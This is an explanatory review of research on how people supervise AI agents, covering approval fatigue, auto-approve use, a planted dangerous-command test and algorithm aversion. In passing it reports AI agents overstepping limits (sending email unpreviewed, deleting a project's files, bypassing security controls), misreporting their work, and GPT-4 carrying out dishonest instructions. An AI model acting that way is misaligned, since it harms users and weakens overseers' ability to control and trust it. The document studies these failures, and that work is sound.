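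Some participants may have sincerely thought the AI would choose better. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to it gave this reason, while 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Those who thought the AI would choose better had little basis for the belief, because the researchers had told them nothing about how it worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves. Sincere belief also doesn't easily explain why ratings of the AI rose when the donation became real. But the rise was small, so self-persuasion probably accounts for only part of the demand.

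People can also avoid responsibility by keeping their instructions vague. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported die rolls and earned one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to tell a program exactly which number to report for each roll, about 50% when they chose example data to train the program, and about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

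The dial let people profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly. An instruction to an agent such as "get me the biggest refund you can" gives people a similar way to avoid being explicit. The 15% figure is strict because it counts every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and some participants may not have seen an intermediate setting that way. Results were similar when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial.

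The experiment doesn't show that the chance to cheat makes people delegate more. When delegation was voluntary, about half of participants chose it however they had to give instructions. Köbis and colleagues had expected more to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but vagueness only changed what people asked for. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from AI than from human assistants in the die-roll task, and only slightly more in a tax task.

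But a human assistant may refuse dishonest instructions, which is a check that an AI agent may not provide. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people carried out 42% of fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, while GPT-4, now an old model, carried out 93%.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when players delegated in a game where a whole group shares a risk. The effect of delegation probably depends on what the delegate lets people avoid.

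### A reason not to look

These motives matter for oversight because they affect whether a person wants to know what the agent did. Someone who delegates to save time may skip checking because it takes effort, but she would still welcome a quick warning about a serious mistake. Someone who delegates to avoid a decision may have reason not to look, because checking means facing the decision again. For example, if the agent drafts a refusal to a friend who asked for a loan and the user reads it before it goes out, she has to approve or overrule it, so she ends up deciding whether to refuse the loan.

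An approval prompt then requires what she was trying to avoid. She may have a working stop button and a clear log but still lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, because she would rather not find a problem. A taxpayer who asked for the biggest possible refund has a similar reason not to read the return.

Another experiment by Dykstra and colleagues supports part of this argument. Participants gave up control 52% of the time when doing so would almost certainly spare them the decision, but 43% of the time when they had to state their own choice anyway. So some people find delegation less attractive if they still have to decide.

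None of these experiments tested whether people avoid checking an AI's choice when they can. The donors in Karlsruhe had no way to find out what the AI had chosen. Hüholt and Szech question whether keeping a human in the loop will work if that human wants to evade responsibility, but their concern is an inference from people's motives. Testing this would require letting participants inspect the AI's choice and recording how many did.

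### High trust, but not full delegation

Most people say they would check an AI's work when researchers ask them directly. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports an online study with 56 participants from the Politecnico di Milano, a technical university. Each participant watched seven short videos of everyday actions and answered a question about each one. They then read an answer that the website attributed to an AI and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. Finally, they said whether they would reject its help with summarising a similar video, use it but verify the output independently, or delegate the task fully.

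Participants chose verification in 58.7% of the 392 trials, rejection in 29.1% and full delegation in 12.2%. They were much more willing to delegate after an answer they trusted more than they usually did. But in 79.3% of the trials with high trust (a rating of 3 or 4), participants kept control, usually by verifying. Even at the maximum rating, they chose full delegation in only 27 of 64 trials.

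The reverse, full delegation without high trust, occurred in just three trials. It may be more common outside the study, where someone short of time might delegate to an agent they distrust. Participants also became more willing to delegate over the seven tasks, but their trust didn't rise in the same way. The study doesn't show whether familiarity, fatigue or something else caused the change.

The sample was small and unusual, with an average age of 24 and about 80% of participants studying computer science and engineering. More importantly, participants only stated what they intended to do. Choosing to verify required no effort because they never had to follow through, so the study probably overstates how often they would check an agent's work in practice.

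## How closely do people supervise the agents they use?

The students in Milan only said how they would check an AI's work, while usage records show what people do when checking takes time and the work is their own. Anthropic has published the largest set of these records, drawn from Claude Code, and has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely leave the agent to work alone.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often people use auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking first, and how often they interrupt the agent while it works. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions, while those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), and more experienced users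 interrupted about 9%. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a change in how they supervise agents. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, their more frequent interruptions are a sign that they are still watching.

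### Does watching replace approving?

The figures fit that reading, but also others. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from occasional users from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approve may simply be people changing a setting they never wanted.

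The two trends may also come from different sessions. Both rates are averages over all interactive use, so the extra interruptions could come mainly from sessions in which people still approved each action. If so, they would be little evidence of how closely people watch an agent on auto-approve.

Both interruption rates are low, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. That isn't necessarily careless, because most turns may need no correction. But an interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted the right turns. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 turns and does something harmful in ten of them. A user who interrupts 90 turns at random will stop about one of the ten, but a user who stops all ten and interrupts 80 others has the same 9% interruption rate.

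People's reasons for interrupting an agent suggest what they are watching for. Anthropic had its model, Claude, sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In other cases, they had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Most of these interruptions look like ordinary management of the work. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the listed causes, but the list covers only about two-thirds of interruptions, and some "corrections" may have prevented harm.

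People also seem to be less involved when the work is more complex. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none.

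Independent data suggest a different pattern: people mostly correct the agent after it has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they pushed back on its output, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. The researchers work at Stanford, but about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so they are outsiders studying much the same product. The developers are also early adopters who were willing to work in public.

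Correcting the agent afterwards works better for programming than for sending email, because a developer can discard bad code before anyone uses it, but the developer still has to notice the problem. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Code from those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves. Developers kept 65.0% of what the agent wrote in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this could be because the agent's work was better or because people examined it less.

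In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed the available checks, or code with a defect those checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

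Watching an agent and stepping in can work well when failures are easy to see. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI said they paid little attention to what an agent was doing unless it wasn't working. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent ran. Neither would be likely to catch a defect that caused no obvious problem.

### Prompts, plans and standing rules

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published six months after the company's first report, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

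A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 995, or 99.5%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many people are clicking by reflex. As evidence, it notes that users reject 39% of the plans in which Claude Code outlines the work it proposes to do.

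The contrast between plans and commands shows that users are willing to say no, but not that they read plans more carefully than commands. A plan combines many choices, and a user who dislikes one may send the whole plan back, whereas a command is usually one small step in work the user has already agreed to.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests why people might care more about plans. It examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. On average, the agent took about ten actions per instruction. When people are asked to approve a single command, they are therefore judging the part of the job they have mostly handed over. They may have no opinion about which command the agent should use, and may not know enough to form one.

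Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts by setting standing rules. A standing rule determines in advance whether the agent may take a whole class of actions, must ask first, or may never take them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. Such a rule can be narrow, for example allowing only a code formatter, but Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who had written such a rule had given the agent very broad permission. The share of users with these rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

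Others turn permission checks off altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 97% approval rate counts only the prompts that people still see, so it leaves out much of what agents do. For example, a user who has allowed every Python program is no longer asked to approve one, even if it is harmful.

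### A planted dangerous command

To test whether people would catch a dangerous action, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run, even if approved.

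Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also put the same commands through automated review, in which another AI model, not the user, allows or blocks each action. Anthropic reports that this review blocked 937 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers had refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
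|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The model alone blocked 937, so human review would have added 6, an improvement of about half a percentage point. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the model blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). The second figure is uncertain because there were so few cases, but it doesn't suggest that people were good at finding what the model missed.

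These testers, however, answered ordinary prompts all session without knowing what the model had decided, so they weren't acting as a second check after the model. People might examine cases more closely if they saw only a few doubtful ones, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, and automated review showed no such decline. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

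Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the failures. If every tester had caught the command at the 17% rate seen early in a session, about 179 would have caught it instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it. A product that asked less often might bring people back to the early rate, but that rate was already low.

The vendor's role and the artificial setting limit what the experiment can show. Anthropic designed the study and published it while announcing that it would make automated review the default, so it had a commercial reason to welcome the result. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, which may have made them careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted prompt, so the experiment shows only how people respond to a danger they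 have no reason to expect. It can't show whether they would check more carefully after a scare, as one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees did after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands either reviewer blocked in the experiment. A reviewer who blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. In Anthropic's earlier tests on employees' ordinary work, automated review blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%.

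Automated review did less well on actions that were not planted. In the same earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach from employees' sessions. It often recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic wrote that switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment with paid testers doesn't contradict this, but it suggests that few people check that carefully.

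### People do better when danger is common

Two independent experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

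In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed 80 volunteers 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 who saw a conventional approval prompt refused 45.0% of the unsafe requests and 8.3% of the harmless ones. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own because the problem was something the agent had done several steps earlier. For example, the agent might ask to send a file to an approved recipient after filling it with data the user had said not to share.

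Participants in both experiments could tell good requests from bad ones to some extent, so the 13.6% in Anthropic's study isn't a fixed limit on human ability. Several differences could explain the gap, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell which mattered most. The participants only had to judge requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were also trying to get coding work done. Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language, while Anthropic's testers read commands. Bad requests were also common in both experiments, at 7 in 18 and one in two, so attentive participants would soon have learned to expect them.

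Everyday use is probably closer to Anthropic's test in that serious danger is rare. In the company's February study, only 0.8% of agent actions on the public API appeared irreversible, and most of those would have been legitimate, such as sending an email to a customer. Someone who checks carefully may find nothing wrong for weeks. Even when bad requests were common and judging them was the only job, people approved 40% of them in one experiment and 55% in the other.

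### Preference, habit or fatigue?

People who approve the same kind of request a hundred times may want the agent to do it, but they may also be approving out of habit or have stopped reading because they are tired. A product could learn from these approvals and stop asking about similar actions. That would be what the user wanted if they had considered each request, but if they had been clicking without reading, the agent would keep taking actions they had never considered.

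Some approvals do express a preference. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the participants who reviewed every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. If participants had been approving by reflex, the two rates would have been similar. They also had little time to tire, since they made eighteen decisions in about eleven minutes. Yan counts the airport call as overreach, but many participants may have welcomed it.

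People can approve of an action and still want to be asked about it first. Another group of 35 participants first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. When the agent then asked about overreach under those rules, they approved it in 133 of 199 cases (67%). A system that learned only from the approvals might learn to stop asking these people, although they had explicitly said they wanted to be asked.

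Programmers themselves report more habit and haste. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

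Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, and that a product should not treat it alone as evidence of a lasting preference. They didn't observe anyone answering prompts, so they can't tell how much each factor contributes. They did find that some people who approve requests would not say they had made a decision.

People's descriptions of their own vigilance are a poor guide to how closely they supervise agents. In the same survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, which could mean that programmers save their attention for risky requests. But about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early in a session, though developers might do better with their own files at stake. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people respond to deception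 through AI agents, 75.9% of participants said they check an agent's work and about 75.3% felt sure they could spot problems, but only 24% noticed the security disclaimer at the start.

Fatigue may do more harm by leading people to switch prompts off than by making them misread one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 105 of them, the way the user reviewed actions contributed to the problem. Of these, 80 involved auto-approved actions and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some involving both. Someone who approves a prompt to run a setup script, for example, may do so without being tired or wanting to hand over control, because the prompt looks routine and doesn't show what the script will do.

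Zhong and colleagues argue that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. The reports are consistent with this, but they can't show how often it happens, and neither can the Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected. The reports leave out anyone who auto-approved for a year without trouble and anyone who prevented a disaster by reading a prompt.

Turning off permission prompts is a more deliberate choice than clicking "allow" for the hundredth time. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees knew that accepting work unchecked was a bad idea, and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Other people supervise less because they prefer to, having decided that the task isn't important enough to deserve the effort, and sometimes that is sensible.

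But the choice depends on the alternatives. Someone who has to pick between hundreds of prompts and none may pick none, but still want the agent to ask before it deletes a folder. People may also keep a setting after they no longer need it. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so that it could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

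## What makes people take control back?

A user can take control back by stopping a single action, such as one email reply, or by ending the delegation. Stopping single actions doesn't necessarily lead a user to end the delegation. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, but they have kept using it.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known explanation is that people give up on an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies. In the first, 361 participants in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They used facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

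Three groups of participants first went through 15 practice forecasts with no money at stake. One group saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true results, another saw how their own did, and the third saw both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentile points of the truth. The choice covered all ten, so nobody could use the model for some applicants and overrule it for others.

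Collins, in *An example data analysis*, reran the analysis on the original data and obtained these counts:

| Forecasts seen in practice | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 59 of 91 | 65% |
| Only their own | 57 of 90 | 63% |
| Only the model's | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Both | 21 of 90 | 23% |

Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were far less likely to rely on it than those who hadn't. Seeing their own mistakes didn't make people less willing to rely on themselves, although those mistakes were larger than the model's. In the paid round, participants missed by 27 percentile points on average and the model missed by 22. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the smaller studies that difference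 could have been due to chance.

Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. In a larger online study, 1,036 participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed 6. People who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own expected about 16 from the model and 9 from themselves. Their expectations of the model were more realistic, and they still thought it would do better than they would, which was a good reason to choose it.

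Among participants who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. This gap is much smaller than the one in the admissions study, perhaps because the model's errors were only about half as large as the participants' own.

The choice in these studies is more like ending a delegation than stopping one action, because participants were deciding about all the upcoming paid forecasts. But they had never relied on the model for money, so those who rejected it were, strictly speaking, refusing to start delegating. Participants also saw a run of good and bad forecasts together, so the studies can't show how people react to a single terrible mistake.

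Later work confirms that people respond to AI errors, but not that they give up on AI quickly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, played alongside AI agents. In one part of the game, any player or agent could answer before the moderator finished reading the question. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of that question and could cost it five points. Between questions, a team could take back control by muting an agent for the rest of the game. One team immediately asked to mute an agent that had answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

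An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. Of all mutings, 73% came later than the ideal moment, 18% came earlier and 9% came on time. This is a harsh standard, because finding the ideal moment requires knowing all the questions and the agent's answers in advance. A real team has to see some errors before it can tell that an agent is unreliable. Muting still raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and they gained 79% of the points that perfect timing would have brought.

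Muted agents still suggested answers in another part of the game, where the players had the final say, so a team could stop an agent from acting but keep its advice. Similarly, an email user can let an agent draft replies but not send them.

### When delegation stops paying

People may also take control back because delegating earned them too little. Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis are testing this with four games in which a player's interests can conflict with other people's. In the Dictator Game, for example, one player decides how much money to share with another. Participants play for themselves in one situation, must delegate to an AI agent in another, and choose between the two in a third. When they delegate, they still decide how the agent should behave, for instance by setting its rules or writing its prompt.

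RC Trust (2026), the research centre behind the experiments, reports that in all four games people were more likely to delegate again when delegation had earned them more money, and less likely when playing for themselves had earned more. The experiments measure whether people renew or end a delegation. The centre has announced only first results, without effect sizes, so it isn't clear how strongly earnings influence the choice.

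Using earnings to decide whether to delegate is sensible when the person who delegates bears all the consequences, but it does little for anyone else. Delegation led to more generous choices in the Dictator Game and reduced cooperation in the other three games. Generosity costs the player money, so people guided only by earnings would tend to stop delegating in the one game where it made them treat others better.

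This kind of learning also requires people to compare results. A player can see what each method earned, but someone whose agent answers her email rarely finds out what her own replies would have achieved. How gains are shared may also affect whether people take control back. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses an earlier game in which artificial delegates played for a group facing a shared risk. Most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves, possibly because some had gained much more than others.

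### Beliefs carried over from other tasks

Many agents do several kinds of work, and a user's experience with one kind affects what she expects from the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gave 240 US adults three tasks with the same simulated AI assistant, which was scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

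Participants partly carried their impression of the AI from one task to the next, even though the tasks were unrelated. Someone who ended one task with an estimate of the AI 10 points higher began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task made no further difference once the analysis accounted for the participant's impression.

Participants also learned slowly. Biswas and colleagues found that participants revised their estimates in the right direction after new evidence, but only about half as far as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose a user thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right, and is as sure of that estimate as if she had already seen nine answers. If the next answer is wrong, her estimate should fall to (9 × 0.70 + 0) / 10 = 63%. Moving only half as far would leave her at about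 66%.

Seeing errors can put people off algorithms even though they revise their beliefs cautiously, because a small change in belief can reverse a close decision. A user who thinks the agent is only slightly better than she is may take the work back after losing a little confidence in it. People may also react more strongly to failures than to successes, which the main estimate can't show because it uses one rate for both.

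Another difference is that Biswas and colleagues' participants decided about one answer at a time and could return to the AI in the next round, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made one choice for all the paid forecasts. Biswas and colleagues' newer experiment therefore measures whether people keep a single decision for themselves, rather than whether they stop using the AI altogether.

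Users may be slow to take control back if they carry their trust in an agent over from one task to another and are slow to revise it. Someone impressed by an agent's email summaries may expect too much when it first books her a flight, and it may take several bad bookings to correct that impression. A bad booking could also make her take back other work that the agent was doing well.

### Confidence in oneself

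Whether people keep a decision also depends on how good they think they are at it. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, an extra 10 points of belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, for a given level of self-confidence. An extra 10 points of self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14%, for a given belief in the AI. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.)

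The trivia tournaments show how confidence can mislead people. In the part of the game where players had the final say, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw two AI agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided what to submit. This measures whether people overrule a single answer, not whether they end a delegation.

Only 7.7% of the answers teams submitted differed from both AI agents' answers, and this was more common when the team was highly confident. When teams had no answer or weren't confident in it, they adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of cases. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the agents' answers and 81.7% of the time afterwards.

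In the published version of the paper, Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.5% of the cases where they could have. They failed to replace a wrong answer with a correct AI one in 3.7% of the cases where they could have, but that rate rose to 60.7% when one of the agents agreed with the team's wrong answer. Players seem to have treated that agreement as confirmation. The agents' confidence scores were little help, since teams that relied on them to settle a question were right only 52.3% of the time.

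Being good at trivia didn't make a team good at using AI. The only team that didn't benefit from muting its agents was a strong one, because it muted them too readily. Teams of middling skill were best at avoiding both too much and too little trust in the AI. Nine teams are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests a problem for oversight. People may take control back on the tasks where they feel most competent, which aren't necessarily the ones where the agent is weakest. Their confidence could become even less reliable if their skills fade while the agent does the work.

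### Actions the user would not have authorised

People can also object to something that an agent did well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. They worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated several aspects of the experience from 1 to 5, with these average results:

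| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview. All 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted beyond what she would have authorised.

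Delegation regret can occur even when the agent follows its instructions. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The two are compatible because there was no text to approve when the student gave the instruction, and the student might have wanted to add or remove something after reading it. Regret also arose over actions other than sending messages. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without telling them.

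The researchers designed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, because a student could lose marks for handing in the wrong file. Yet students trusted the agent more on that task and had much less desire to approve its actions. The agent only identified the file, so students could check its answer before submitting anything, whereas the email had already reached someone else and couldn't be recalled.

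High stakes alone therefore don't seem to make people want control back. They may want it back because an action is irreversible, because other people see it, or both. Pochampally and colleagues caution that the two tasks differ in too many ways to separate these causes. The email also had the lowest success rating, so trust may have dropped partly because the result was less satisfactory.

These ratings measure how much students wanted to approve individual actions. Despite the regret, no student ruled out using the agent in future. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, while seven would use it for many everyday ones. The students were also judging a single email, and might want fewer approval prompts after a hundred.

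### Failures that go unnoticed

People can react only to what they notice. The forecasters and trivia players learned the correct answers, and the students knew that the email had gone out. Someone who uses an agent at work often gets no such feedback.

Mittal and colleagues' survey, which found that the most severe failures seemed hardest to notice, also asked people whether they would delegate again. Each participant considered five of 23 kinds of failure, either recalling one they had experienced or imagining it happening to them. They rated how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks afterwards. The survey therefore measures whether people say they would keep delegating, not whether they would stop an action in progress.

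More serious failures tended to seem less noticeable (the rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly opposite). Bypassing a security control had an average severity of 4.24 out of 5, and people's average willingness to delegate again after it was only 2.14 out of 5. But 5 of the 17 participants who rated this failure had experienced it, whereas 13 of 16 had encountered an agent that flattered them or apologised too much. Agents may rarely bypass security controls, or users may rarely find out when they do. If users rarely find out, one of the failures most likely to make them take control back will often have no effect on what they delegate.

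On the five-point scale, participants who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than those who thought it plausible but had only imagined it. They also rated the failure as less serious and easier to notice. Perhaps real failures are milder than imagined ones, or people learn to deal with them.

The difference could also arise because the researchers recruited people who regularly used agents, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience was unlikely to take part. Participants could also report only the failures they had noticed. Someone whose agent had bypassed a security control without their knowledge would have reported that this had never happened to them. This makes the failures people experience look easier to notice than failures in general.

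Many participants described continuing to use the agent but changing its instructions, restricting its permissions or checking more of its work. This response falls between stopping one action and ending the delegation. Changes to instructions were the most common of the longer-term measures they proposed, at 36%. People tended to choose restrictions after an agent had overstepped its authority, and manual checks after it had misreported its work.

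One participant asked an agent for a targeted fix, then discarded all of its changes and made the fix by hand. The participant rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, but now reviews the changes before saving them instead of trusting the agent's summary. This habit can reveal failures that the summary leaves out, as long as the participant keeps it up after a long run of changes without problems.

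## Can people still step in after handing over control?

A user who notices a failure and wants to take back control may still be unable to. She has to be paying attention at the right moment, understand what is happening, and have a way to intervene that takes effect before the harm is done. She may also need the skill to do the job herself.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can weaken the abilities people need to step in. The paper is mainly about industrial plant operators, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

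A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. Operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator who once moved a plant smoothly to a new setting may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced one does. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong, so operators need more skill than usual when they are out of practice. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

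Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", and that the most successful automated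 systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies rather than running an experiment. An email agent is also easier to stop than many industrial systems. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. An email agent can usually stop halfway through a job without making things worse, and stopping it takes no skill at handling email. Its user needs skill and understanding mainly to recognise when it should stop, and to repair or finish the work afterwards.

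### Attention to a system that usually works

Automation complacency means people check a system less because it usually works. It differs from approval fatigue, which comes from the number of approval prompts.

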